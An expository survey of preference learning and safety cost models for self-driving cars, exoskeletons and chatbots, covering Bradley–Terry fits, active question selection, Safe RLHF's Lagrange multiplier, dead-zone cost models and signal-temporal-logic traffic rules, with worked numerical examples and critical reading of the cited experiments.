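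This is decent evidence from one artificial game in which the players knew the rewards. A passenger in traffic may not know how sharply a car can brake, and then she cannot tell whether a late stop was a poor decision or the best one left. Regret is also harder to compute, since it requires the best policy for every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated it with a set of policies they had computed beforehand.

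Many engineers fit summed reward anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if the people answering were judging by regret, the fitted numbers approximate how much worse each action is than the best one, although the engineer takes them for reward. Lin and Brown (2026) explain in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that a policy that maximises those numbers is still the right one. However, the numbers would be a poor measure of harm, because the least bad way to crash when a collision is unavoidable has a regret of zero, and so does a gentle stop on an empty road.

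### Hand-chosen and learned features

For a small number of answers to go a long way, the model needs few unknowns. A common solution is to describe each trajectory by a handful of *features*, such as speed or distance from other cars, and learn only how much weight the user gives to each:

$$u(\tau)=w_1\Phi_1(\tau)+w_2\Phi_2(\tau)+\dots$$

Each Φ is a feature summed over the trajectory, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Such a model is easy to inspect, but it cannot learn that a passenger cares about the gap to a pedestrian if no feature measures that gap.

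Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tested how much a learned feature improves a preference model's predictions. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared a hundred pairs of trajectories for a simulated car that shares the road with one other vehicle. The basic model used four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight down the road and keeping away from the other car. The extended model added a fifth, a small neural network trained on the same driver's answers. On 75 further pairs, the extended model predicted the choices of 14 of the 15 drivers more accurately than the basic model, by 2 to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the basic model already predicted best.

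Adding the learned feature also made the ideal trajectories vary from driver to driver. With hand-coded features alone, almost everyone's ideal trajectory had looked the same, as in earlier work with this simulator.

A neural network can still only use the inputs it receives. This one received the distance to the other car but not its direction, so it gave the same score to being ahead of the car and being behind it. After the researchers added an input for whether the gap was opening or closing, the model showed that one driver preferred to be in front. They report that the ideal trajectories under the extended model stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the driver whose training had failed. A learned feature may therefore improve most users' models but make one user's car drive worse, which is a reason to check each model separately before using it in a car.

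### One best fit or many

Minimising the loss gives a single set of weights, with no indication of how far to trust it. A *Bayesian posterior* instead keeps every plausible set of weights and gives each a probability, which it updates after each answer:

$$p(w\mid\text{answer})\propto P(\text{answer}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

Suppose an engineer thinks the passenger is equally likely to care mostly about the gap to the pedestrian, which would make A's utility 2 higher than B's, or mostly about time, which would make it 1 lower. The passenger would pick A with a probability of 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If she picks A, the probability that she cares mostly about the gap rises from 50% to 77%, and another choice of the same kind would raise it to 91%. If the engineer kept only the best-fitting possibility, he or she would conclude after one answer that the passenger cares mostly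 about the gap.

Real models have far more than two candidates, so researchers approximate. Katz and colleagues drew random samples from the posterior over the weights. Christiano and colleagues' networks were too large for that, so they trained three on different samples of the answers and used the disagreement among them as a rough measure of uncertainty.

### Choosing the next question

A comparison has two possible answers, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Fifty pairs of 20-second clips take over half an hour to watch, and the drivers who helped Katz and colleagues each answered 175 questions. Paid contractors will answer thousands of questions, but someone who has just bought a car probably won't.

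*Active* methods try to choose the questions whose answers will be most informative. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program construct pairs of trajectories that a car could follow. The program searched for the pair whose answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. In simulated driving, this approached the correct reward faster than asking unselected questions or choosing among existing trajectories.

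Volume is an imperfect measure of what an answer teaches. If the two clips are identical, either answer has a probability of one half under every hypothesis. It therefore removes half of the total weight, as much as any question can guarantee, and leaves the hypotheses exactly as likely relative to one another as they were before. Later methods maximise *information gain* instead:

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big].$$

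*H* is uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is how unsure the program is of the answer, and the second is how unsure the user would be. For two identical clips, both terms are 1, so the gain is 0. A choice between the early stop and driving through the crosswalk also has a gain of nearly 0, because almost everybody would pick the stop. The choice between A and B, with the two equally likely hypotheses about the passenger, has a gain of 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. Subtracting the user's uncertainty also steers the program away from questions she would find hard to answer.

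The most informative question may still be absurd. Katz and colleagues show one in which the user must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and starts to reverse. Her answer would reveal something about how she weighs collisions against lane keeping, but little about how she wants to be driven. The researchers instead chose two sets of weights that were both plausible and far apart, and showed the best trajectory for each. In theory this yields somewhat less information, but it lets the user compare two ways of driving that could happen.

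*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) raises another criticism, pointing to evidence that choosing questions by uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal. Two sets of weights may differ considerably and still make the car stop 6 m short of every crosswalk, so finding out which set is correct wastes a question.

Rough approximations can also make learning worse. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their three networks disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Computing good questions also takes time, so the user has to wait. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) shorten the wait by generating questions in batches, but later questions in a batch then cannot use the answers to earlier ones.

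### Staying away from intolerable options

When a program shows options on a screen, a bad one wastes a few seconds of the user's time. But if she has to experience the options, a program that explores freely may frighten or hurt her, and she may well stop using it.

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *ROIAL* with a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Three people without disabilities each tried 40 of 1,750 possible gaits, which differed in step length, step duration and two kinds of pelvis movement. After each gait, the wearer rated it very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also say whether it was better than the one before. "Very bad" meant that the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. These gaits form the *region of avoidance*, and the rest form the *region of interest*.

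The program proposes a gait only if

$$\hat u+\lambda\hat\sigma>b,$$

where *û* is the estimated utility of the gait, σ̂ is the uncertainty of that estimate and *b* is the border of the region of avoidance. Among the gaits that pass, it picks the most informative. The engineer sets the caution through λ. Take a gait with an estimated utility of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.5 and a border at 0. With λ at 0.45 the left side is 0.325 and the wearer may have to try the gait, but with λ at −0.45 it is −0.125 and the program leaves it out.

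In simulations, the cautious setting reduced the number of very bad options tried. It also predicted preferences among the tolerable options about as well as unrestricted exploration did, at least on the smooth artificial functions that Li and colleagues used.

The evidence from the wearers is weaker. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating, but with only four categories, random guesses would be that close about two times in three if the ratings were evenly spread. The ratings were also noisy. Li and colleagues expected them to be less reliable than comparisons, because wearers have to remember every gait so far to rate consistently, but only the last two to make a comparison.

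The method lowers the number of intolerable trials but cannot rule them out, because the program picks the first gait at random and has to learn from the wearer's ratings which gaits are tolerable. That risk is acceptable when the result is an awkward step, but a car learning how close it can come to pedestrians should test the worst options in a simulator.

### Fewer questions from each user

Some researchers try to learn more than one bit at a time. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to the comparisons, so that a passenger can say she chose A because of the gap. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) say that learning a complicated function from yes-or-no answers alone is very inefficient, so they combine comparisons with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

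Two papers from 2026 change where the clips and the answers come from. Kazantzidis and colleagues criticise methods that compute new questions after every round of answers, because this takes a lot of computation and the user has to stay available throughout. Their method takes all its clips from the few minutes that a person spends driving in the simulator. In tests with real users, this greatly reduced the computing time and sometimes improved the result. It also reduces waiting, but not necessarily the number of comparisons.

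Asking all the questions in one round is also known to be risky. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The risk may be smaller for Kazantzidis and colleagues, because a person who deliberately drives both well and badly probably covers more situations than an untrained policy does.

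Lin and Brown reuse answers that other people have already given. They assume that users have different goals but agree on what is unsafe, so they model each user's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty for unsafe situations. If the penalty is large enough, a safe clip always scores higher than an unsafe one. For clips of 20 steps with a personal reward between −1 and 1 per step, any penalty above 40 is enough. Their method learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences, then trains a policy to combine these skills for a new task without asking anyone further questions about safety. In simulated environments, it caused far less harm than training on the task reward alone and did about as well at the task as methods that were given the true safety rule.

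The more users agree, the fewer questions a carmaker has to ask each new passenger. Nearly everyone would call it unsafe to drive through an occupied crosswalk, so the carmaker need not ask each new passenger about that. But people who agree on this may still disagree about whether stopping 1 m short of the crosswalk is safe, so the carmaker would have to ask each of them.

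## Learning where safe ends and unsafe begins

Comparisons alone cannot show where acceptable behaviour ends, so engineers add safety labels and fit a *cost model* to both the comparisons and the labels. It works like the preference models for utility, except that it scores only harm. Higher scores are worse, and zero is the limit of acceptable behaviour.

### A label as a comparison with the limit

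Safety labels and comparisons look like different kinds of data, but one assumption puts them on the same scale. Imagine a trajectory that lies exactly at the passenger's limit. Its cost is zero by definition, and nobody has to film it or even describe it. Calling a trajectory τ safe then amounts to preferring it to the imaginary one. Since lower costs are better, the Bradley–Terry model (with β at 1) gives

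$$P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\sigma\big(0-C(\tau)\big)=\sigma(-C(\tau))=\frac{1}{1+e^{C(\tau)}},$$

where σ is the logistic function and *C*(τ) is the cost of the trajectory. The passenger calls a trajectory safe 88% of the time if its cost is −2, half the time if its cost is 0, and 27% of the time if its cost is 1.

Suppose her comparisons put the cost of the early stop A 2 units below that of the late stop B. Costs of −1 and 1 fit those answers, but so do −3 and −1, or 9 and 11. If she calls A safe and B unsafe, −1 and 1 fit best. If she calls both safe, −3 and −1 fit better, and the model describes someone who prefers A but would accept either. Both cases rule out costs of 9 and 11, which would give A only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being called safe.

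In training, each label adds a term to the loss from the comparisons:

$$L_{\text{label}}=-\sum\big[\,s\ln\sigma(-C)+(1-s)\ln\sigma(C)\big],$$

where *s* is 1 if the person called the trajectory safe and 0 if not.

### Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people choose the better of two answers. That choice is hard when a user has asked how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan is closer to what the user wanted, but a refusal is safer, so the person choosing must decide how much each consideration counts.

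Dai and colleagues asked paid workers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first labeled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for each quality. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The gain is modest, and the workers still disagreed often.

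The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The rankings mattered even though the labels already separated safe answers from unsafe ones. Harmlessness improved much less when they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of collecting judgements and training, the figure was 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The drop cannot be attributed to the cost model alone, because from the second round onwards the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. A control run is more informative because it used first-round data, from before those prompts were added.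 When workers gave a single overall preference, helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness rose much less than it did with separate judgements.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Once reward and cost are separate, training needs a rule for trading one against the other. Dai and colleagues multiply the cost by an adjustable weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and subtract the result from the reward. If *R* and *C* are the total reward and cost of a trajectory and *d* is the cost limit, the problem becomes

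$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\big)\Big\}.$$

For a policy over the limit, a larger λ always makes the total smaller, so the minimum has no floor and no amount of reward can compensate. In practice, a program alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d)\big\}.$$

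The weight rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size η sets how fast.

In the crosswalk example, a late stop has a cost of 1, an early stop has a cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. Suppose that stopping late saves time worth 3 points of reward. If λ starts at 1 and η is 1, a late stop is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points more than an early one, so the best policy always stops late. Its average cost is 0.95 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.95 per round, to 1.95, 2.90 and then 3.85. The penalty now outweighs the time saved, and the policy switches to always stopping early. λ then falls by 0.05 per round until it drops below 3, when the policy goes back to stopping late. In the long run λ swings around 3, by less if η is smaller, and the car stops late in about one round in twenty, which matches the limit.

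The value of 3 is in effect the penalty for a late stop. With the weight fixed in advance at 2, the car would always stop late, and with it fixed at 4, the car never would. Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. They did not test any weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist, but someone would have to find it again for each new model and dataset. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes a fixed penalty.

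The multiplier takes time to work, and in the example the car stops late on every approach for the first three rounds. The multiplier also controls only the average cost. Dai and colleagues started with a stricter requirement, that no answer may have a cost above zero, but replaced it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. An average lets very safe behaviour offset unsafe behaviour. For example, nineteen gentle stops with a cost of −1 each and one collision with a cost of 19 average zero. An engineer can require an average below zero, which makes this offsetting harder but still possible.

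Later work has kept the basic design and changed parts of it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer. It also describes HC-RLHF, a successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

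### Finding the unsafe moments

A single cost may be enough for a chatbot's answer, but a car's policy learns from a cost for every step. If a passenger calls a ten-minute drive unsafe, her label doesn't show which part of it she objected to.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, address this with a method called RLSF. They assume that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1, and that engineers already know the cost limit. An evaluator watches a run in segments and calls a segment unsafe if even one step in it is unsafe. The chance that a segment is safe is then the product of the chances for its steps:

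$$P(\text{segment is safe})=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

If each step has a 99% chance of being safe, a segment of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being safe, and one of 1,000 steps has a 0.004% chance. Probabilities this close to zero make training unstable, so Chirra and colleagues give each step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. An unsafe step always gets the label "unsafe", while a safe step gets a mixture of labels, depending on what else happened in the segments where it appears. A safe step ends up with a cost of 1 if it occurred more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

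Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk a hundred times. It always begins to slow down normally 50 m away, but on sixty approaches it stops much too late. The passenger calls those sixty segments unsafe, so the harmless slowing also gets a cost of 1. This kind of error can only make a cost too high. A policy that stays within the limit on the learned costs therefore also stays within it on the true ones, provided that the evaluator makes no mistakes and has judged every situation the policy meets. However, the car becomes overcautious. Shorter segments reduce the error and labelling every step removes it, but that takes far more of the evaluator's time.

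To save some of that time, the program shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar situations. As the policy stabilizes, these situations become rarer, so the program makes fewer queries. In tests, this method needed about 1,950 queries and worked better than choosing 2,000 at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

With a label for every step, RLSF performed almost as well as training on the true costs. In Goal, a simulated task in which a robot drives to a series of targets past obstacles, RLSF had an average return (the total reward per run) of 24.65 and an average cost of 35.08, against a limit of 40. The best run with the true costs had a return of 26.16 and a cost of 34.19. Using the same learned costs, a robot with a different body also kept to the limit without any new labels. A script with access to the true costs supplied all the feedback, so how well the method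 works with human evaluators is still unknown.

### Right order, wrong average

Li and colleagues learn the safety limit along with the costs. They argue that a standard Bradley–Terry cost model can understate risk even if it predicts every comparison correctly.

Suppose a robot makes ten runs. Nine have no collisions, but in the tenth the robot gets stuck among obstacles and collides 300 times. If each collision has a cost of 1, the average cost per run is 30, above the limit of 20. A cost model that scores each good run at 5 and the bad one at 60 ranks the runs correctly and puts each on the correct side of 20. But its average is (9 × 5 + 60)/10 = 10.5, so a policy that drives like this is wrongly counted as within the limit.

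Li and colleagues expect such lopsided costs to be common because one harm tends to lead to another. A robot that has just hit one obstacle, for example, is often badly placed to avoid the next. The costs then have a *heavy tail*, meaning a few very bad runs account for much of the average.

People's answers contain little information about how bad those runs are. An observer would call a run with 30 collisions unsafe, and would give the same label to a run with 300. Once the model predicts that label with near certainty, training hardly raises the cost any further. For an unsafe run, the label's term in the loss is −ln σ(*C*), and its slope is

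$$\frac{d}{dC}\big[-\ln\sigma(C)\big]=\sigma(C)-1=-\sigma(-C).$$

The size of the slope determines how much a training step raises the cost. It is 0.27 at a cost of 1 and less than 0.01 at a cost of 5.

Li and colleagues keep up the pressure by adding a *dead zone* above the limit. Unsafe runs now have to clear a positive number δ instead of zero:

$$\frac{d}{dC}\big[-\ln\sigma(C-\delta)\big]=-\sigma(\delta-C).$$

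With δ at 1, the push on an unsafe run with a cost of 1 grows from 0.27 to 0.50, while safe runs keep the original loss. This change can reverse a verdict. If nine safe runs each have a learned cost of −0.5 and one unsafe run has a learned cost of 4, the average is −0.05 and the policy passes. If the dead zone raises the unsafe run's cost to 5, the average becomes 0.05 and the policy fails.

The researchers prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone always gives an unsafe run a higher cost than the standard loss does. They conclude that it produces a heavier tail, but the proof doesn't establish this. Adding 1 to the cost of every unsafe run would also raise those costs, but wouldn't help separate runs with 30 collisions from runs with 300. The proof also relies on adjusting each run's cost separately, whereas in a neural network all the costs depend on the same parameters. In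 theory, then, the dead zone acts more like a safety margin than a measure of rare disasters.

The full method also adds a small bonus for variety in the learned costs, which gives the policy clearer signals about what to avoid. On Goal, removing the bonus lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7 at about the same cost, and making it ten times as large lowered the return to 6.5. During policy training, the evaluator also labels small batches of new runs, and the program adjusts δ so that the share of runs with a positive cost matches the share the evaluator called unsafe. Without any refinement during policy training, the true cost on Goal was 22.70, which is over the limit.

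### True costs in simulation

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where they could count the true harm. In Goal, Push and Button, a robot has to reach a target, push a box to it or press the right button, and each collision has a cost of 1. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot has to move fast, but each time step over a speed limit has a cost of 1. The table gives each policy's true average cost, with its return in brackets.

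| Task (cost limit) | Standard Bradley–Terry | Dead zone | RLSF | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 26.97 (24.26) | 18.50 (23.41) | 8.20 (5.78) | 20.70 (23.50) |
| Push (35) | 41.85 (4.09) | 34.86 (3.20) | 20.05 (1.07) | 36.17 (4.77) |
| Button (40) | 50.78 (9.01) | 37.51 (8.73) | 4.26 (−2.01) | 38.25 (8.96) |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.91 (2,807) | 4.62 (2,659) | 3.66 (2,415) | 4.88 (3,057) |

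The last column shows results for the *oracle*, an agent that learns from the true costs, which are roughly what a perfect cost model would achieve. The standard model exceeded the limit by 35% on Goal and 27% on Button. The dead-zone method stayed within the limit on both, and its return was almost as high as the oracle's, although on Push it was a third lower.

On Button, the standard model was slightly better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, with an accuracy of 82% against 80% for the dead-zone model. But the standard model's policy broke the limit and the dead-zone model's did not, so accuracy alone was a poor basis for choosing between them.

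Standard models don't always understate the risk enough to exceed the limit. On Walker2d, the standard model stayed under it and earned about 5% more return than the dead-zone method, whose extra caution reduced return without preventing any violation.

It's also not certain that the dead zone works by restoring the heavy tail. On Goal, it reduced a standard measure of the distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 42.7 to 16.8. In a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the distance hardly changed, from 6.0 to 5.9. Yet Li and colleagues report that the standard model exceeded the cost limit there too, while the new method did not. An extra margin would explain that result at least as well as a better tail.

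The researchers tried to get the same margin on Goal by giving the standard model a stricter limit. This reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of cost and return than the dead zone. They add that in real use the limit is hidden in people's labels, so nobody would know how far to lower it. The size of the dead zone, δ, is also hard to choose. On Goal, the true cost was 27.46 with δ at 0.1, 18.50 at 1 and 16.49 at 2. The researchers could see that 1 worked best because they knew the true costs, but a carmaker would have only the labels.

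RLSF looks much worse in the table than in its own paper because Li and colleagues gave it labels for long segments. Chirra and colleagues had labelled every step on Goal because the robot touches the small obstacles there only briefly. The low returns in the table match the overcaution that RLSF's designers predicted from long segments. They are still a fair objection to RLSF for anyone who can't label every step.

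According to the appendix, a script rather than a person judged these robot runs, using the true costs and the true limit to generate the comparisons and labels. The researchers acknowledge that their framework assumes feedback without errors. Each method could use 20,000 queries, while fifty comparisons could already overwhelm a participant in the study by Karagulle and colleagues. The runs collected in advance also came from an agent that had learned from the true costs, which would be impossible if those costs were unknown. The experiments are good evidence that a cost model can rank well and still break a limit, but they don't show that anyone could learn a passenger's limit this way.

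One preliminary test did use human judgements. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the Safe RLHF data, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared its answers with those of the starting model. The dead-zone version beat the starting model on harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and the two methods were nearly level on helpfulness.

### Preferences with reasons

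Kazantzidis and colleagues do without a separate cost. Their method, DROPJ, builds safety into the reward through the reasons people give for their choices.

DROPJ's forerunner is ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues published in 2020. ReQueST also starts from a simulator learned from recordings. A program computes the most informative clips, and a person labels moments in them as good, neutral or unsafe. The program then updates the reward model and computes new clips. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute. In DROPJ, the user instead produces the clips by driving in the simulator.

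The simulator, or *world model*, is a set of neural networks that compress each image of the road into a short list of numbers, predict how that list changes after an action, and turn the result back into an image for the user. The researchers trained it on 600 recordings of themselves playing a car-racing game, mostly driving safely but sometimes unsafely. The unsafe examples are essential because a simulator trained only on safe driving could not show what happens when the car leaves the road. For real vehicles, the researchers suggest recording controlled failures, such as stopping gently against foam barriers.

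The user drives ten half-minute episodes in the simulator and then judges pairs of short clips from them. For each pair, she says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which she prefers. Her answers determine *y*, the target for the probability that she prefers the first clip. *y* is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and she prefers the first, and 0.5 if both are unsafe or equally good.

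The 0.75 is a *soft label*. It keeps the utility gap between the two clips at ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas *y* = 1 would let the gap grow without limit.

The user's yes-or-no answers label clips as safe or unsafe, so an engineer could use them to locate the user's limit. DROPJ uses them only to set the strength of a preference, so no value of the learned reward separates safe from unsafe. The method also doesn't learn which of two unsafe clips is worse. It treats a clip in which the car drifts onto the grass the same as one in which the car is on the grass throughout.

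### Do reasons put safety first?

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other goals. In their proof, the model is still undecided and gives each clip a probability of one half. The target differs from that probability by 0.5 for a safety preference and by 0.25 for an ordinary one, so training pushes the model harder on safety. This is correct, but a harder push at one stage of training does not determine what the finished model rewards.

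A small example shows the gap in the argument. Suppose the reward model adds *a* points for each new stretch of road and subtracts *b* points for leaving the road. In the ordinary comparisons, one clip covers one stretch more than the other, and *a* settles at 1.1. In the safety comparisons, both clips cover the same distance but one leaves the road, so *b* keeps growing and has reached 3 when training stops. The model then ranks every pair of clips as the user did, but a shortcut across the grass that gains three stretches scores 3 × 1.1 − 3 = 0.3 points more than staying on the road. Enough progress can still outweigh the penalty, as it can in a hand-written weighted sum. Longer training or a comparison that included such a shortcut would fix this, but the theorem requires neither.

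The results with a real user are more persuasive than the theorem. One person supplied most of the feedback, with 500 comparisons for each main version of the method, and each trained model then drove ten times. The score gave 10 points for a new stretch of track and subtracted 1 for each step on the grass or kerb. Compared with the same method without reasons, DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass (p = 0.02) but also scored significantly lower (p = 0.006). It slowed for bends, where the other cars often kept going and ended up on the grass or spun out.

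When a second person answered all the questions for DROPJ, the resulting car averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass. An agent that learned by trial and error from the true score averaged about 2,800 points but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. Two people and one game are a narrow basis for conclusions, and ten drives by the same trained car do not show how much the outcome would vary with other people's answers.

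Giving reasons took the user little extra time, raising the average per question from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds and the total from 62 to 66 minutes. The safest ReQueST model, which also had one of the highest scores for that method, needed about 102 minutes of labelling, and the user would have had to wait another four hours for the computer to produce the clips. To test how much letting the user drive contributed to the improvement, the researchers kept ReQueST's labels and changed only the source of the clips. The score rose, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06), and time on the grass did not change measurably. So the main benefit of driving in the simulator seems to be that it saves time.

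On a harder course with potholes and other cars, the user named the most serious fault in each pair, and the researchers could set a separate weight for each fault. By the theorem's logic, lowering the weight of ordinary preferences from 1 to 0.75 should have made the car safer. The car hit fewer other cars, but drove over more potholes and spent more time on the grass. The researchers explain that the ordinary preferences had also carried information about safety, because the user had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle it had not yet reached.

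The faults also affected one another. When the researchers lowered the weight on collisions with other cars, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. On a course with potholes but no other cars, weights of 0.95 for grass and 1 for potholes made the car drive onto the grass to keep its distance from the potholes.

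## Keeping learned preferences inside fixed safety rules

A cost limit learned from a driver's answers can't be stricter than the driver. Suppose a driver who likes to roll past stop signs compares an illegal rolling stop with a full one ten times and picks the rolling stop eight times. A Bradley–Terry model then gives the rolling stop a utility about 1.4 higher than the full stop, and a car that maximises utility will roll past the sign. More answers like these only make the estimate more certain. Safety labels don't help either if she labels the rolling stop safe.

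One solution is to encode the law as a fixed rule that learned preferences can't override, and to use a person's preferences only to rank the trajectories that obey it. A user who prefers rolling stops won't get them, but she can still influence how the car approaches the sign and where it stops. Karagulle and colleagues took this approach in 2024. They wrote traffic rules in a formal language that gives every trajectory a score, then adjusted the score to fit each person's choices without changing which trajectories count as legal.

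### The stop-sign rule as a formula

The language is *signal temporal logic* (STL), which expresses requirements on quantities that change over time, such as position and speed. Its basic statements are inequalities, which engineers combine with "and", "or" and "not". Temporal operators fix when a statement must hold: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". If *d* is the distance left to the stop sign and *v* is the car's speed, the rule is

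$$\Diamond\Box(d\ge 0\ \wedge\ v=0)\ \wedge\ \Box(v\ge 0).$$

The rule requires the car to stop before passing the sign, remain stopped, and never reverse. A rolling stop breaks the rule because the speed never reaches zero. The rule applies only to the approach, because otherwise the car could never drive on.

*Robustness* is a signed score for how well a trajectory meets a formula. It is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The calculation starts from the margin of each inequality, so for *d* ≥ 0 a car 3 m short of the sign scores 3 and a car 2 m past it scores −2. "And" takes the lower of two scores, because both parts must hold, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "not" negates the score.

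The condition *v* = 0 combines *v* ≥ 0 and −*v* ≥ 0, and the lower of those two margins is never above zero. Every legal stop would therefore score 0, and the score could not rank one above another. Karagulle and colleagues replaced the condition with a yes-or-no signal that is +∞ when the car stands still and −∞ when it moves. A rolling stop then scores −∞, while the rest of the formula determines the score of a full stop. The ban on reversing, *v* ≥ 0, seems to need similar treatment, because a stationary car meets it with a margin of 0. Taken literally, the ban would again give every legal stop a score of 0, so the researchers' program presumably handles it differently.

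### Why weights cannot excuse a violation

Plain robustness treats a metre of distance and a metre per second of speed as equally valuable, though passengers may not. Weighted STL multiplies the score of each part of the rule by a positive weight before taking the lowest or highest score. Engineers can attach weights to parts of the rule and to moments in time, and the method learns these weights.

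The crosswalk rule makes a convenient example. While a pedestrian is crossing, the car must stay short of the crosswalk and keep below a set speed. A simplified weighted score is

$$r=\min\big(w_1\times\text{gap},\ \ w_2\times\text{speed margin}\big),$$

where the speed margin is how far the car stays below the set speed. Suppose the early stop A follows a fairly fast approach and the late stop B a slow one, while C ends up 5 m beyond the edge of the crosswalk.

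| Trajectory | Gap (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 4 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| C | −5 | 3 | −5 | −20 | −0.05 |

Equal weights put A first. With weights of 4 and 0.5, the speed margin decides the scores of both A and B, so B comes first, which suits a passenger who cares most about a slow approach. C stays last with any positive weights. A tiny weight on the gap brings C's score close to zero, but the score stays negative because the weight is positive. Taking the lowest or highest of several scores doesn't change this, because the sign of the result depends only on the signs of the scores. A trajectory that violates a rule therefore ranks below every trajectory with a positive score.

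If a driver prefers a rolling stop in a comparison, no set of weights can reproduce that answer. The method then looks for weights that reproduce as many of her other answers as possible.

### Eight people, two traffic rules

Karagulle and colleagues searched for the weights by drawing 1,000 random sets, with each weight between 0 and 1, and choosing the set that matched the most answers. Limiting the range doesn't exclude any possible ranking, because any workable set of weights has an equivalent within it that ranks the trajectories the same way. They also tried gradient-based optimization, which was much slower. It predicted 72.4% of the test answers at the stop sign and took too long to converge for the more complicated crosswalk formula.

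The eight participants, aged 25 to 35, each judged fifty pairs of lawful approaches to a stop sign, in addition to the fifty pairs at the crosswalk. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on 35 answers and tested it on the other 15, repeating this for ten random splits. They compared the weighted rule with a Bradley–Terry model and a *support vector machine* (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The Bradley–Terry model and the SVM both used the unweighted robustness and a summary of the frequencies in the car's motion as inputs.

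| Test | Weighted rule | Bradley–Terry | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Answers predicted, crosswalk | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Legal run ranked above illegal one, trained on legal runs only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Legal run ranked above illegal one, violations added to training | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The differences at the stop sign are too small to mean much, since one answer in a test set of 15 accounts for 6.7 percentage points. The lead at the crosswalk is not strong evidence either, because it comes from only eight people. But the weighted rule predicted people's choices about as well as models that didn't have to satisfy a rule.

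The last two rows come from one participant's models for the stop sign. The researchers simulated a hundred illegal approaches and paired each with a legal one. The weighted rule scores 100% by construction, so the results for the other two models are more informative. Both were trained only on legal runs, so training did not constrain their scores for illegal ones. They ranked the violation higher more often than not, although the participant had never expressed such a preference.

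Adding fifty pairs with a violation to the training data largely fixed this, and the SVM then made no mistakes on the fifty test pairs. Karagulle and colleagues reply that this still guarantees nothing about other pairs, and that examples of dangerous behaviour usually have to come from simulators, which may be unrealistic.

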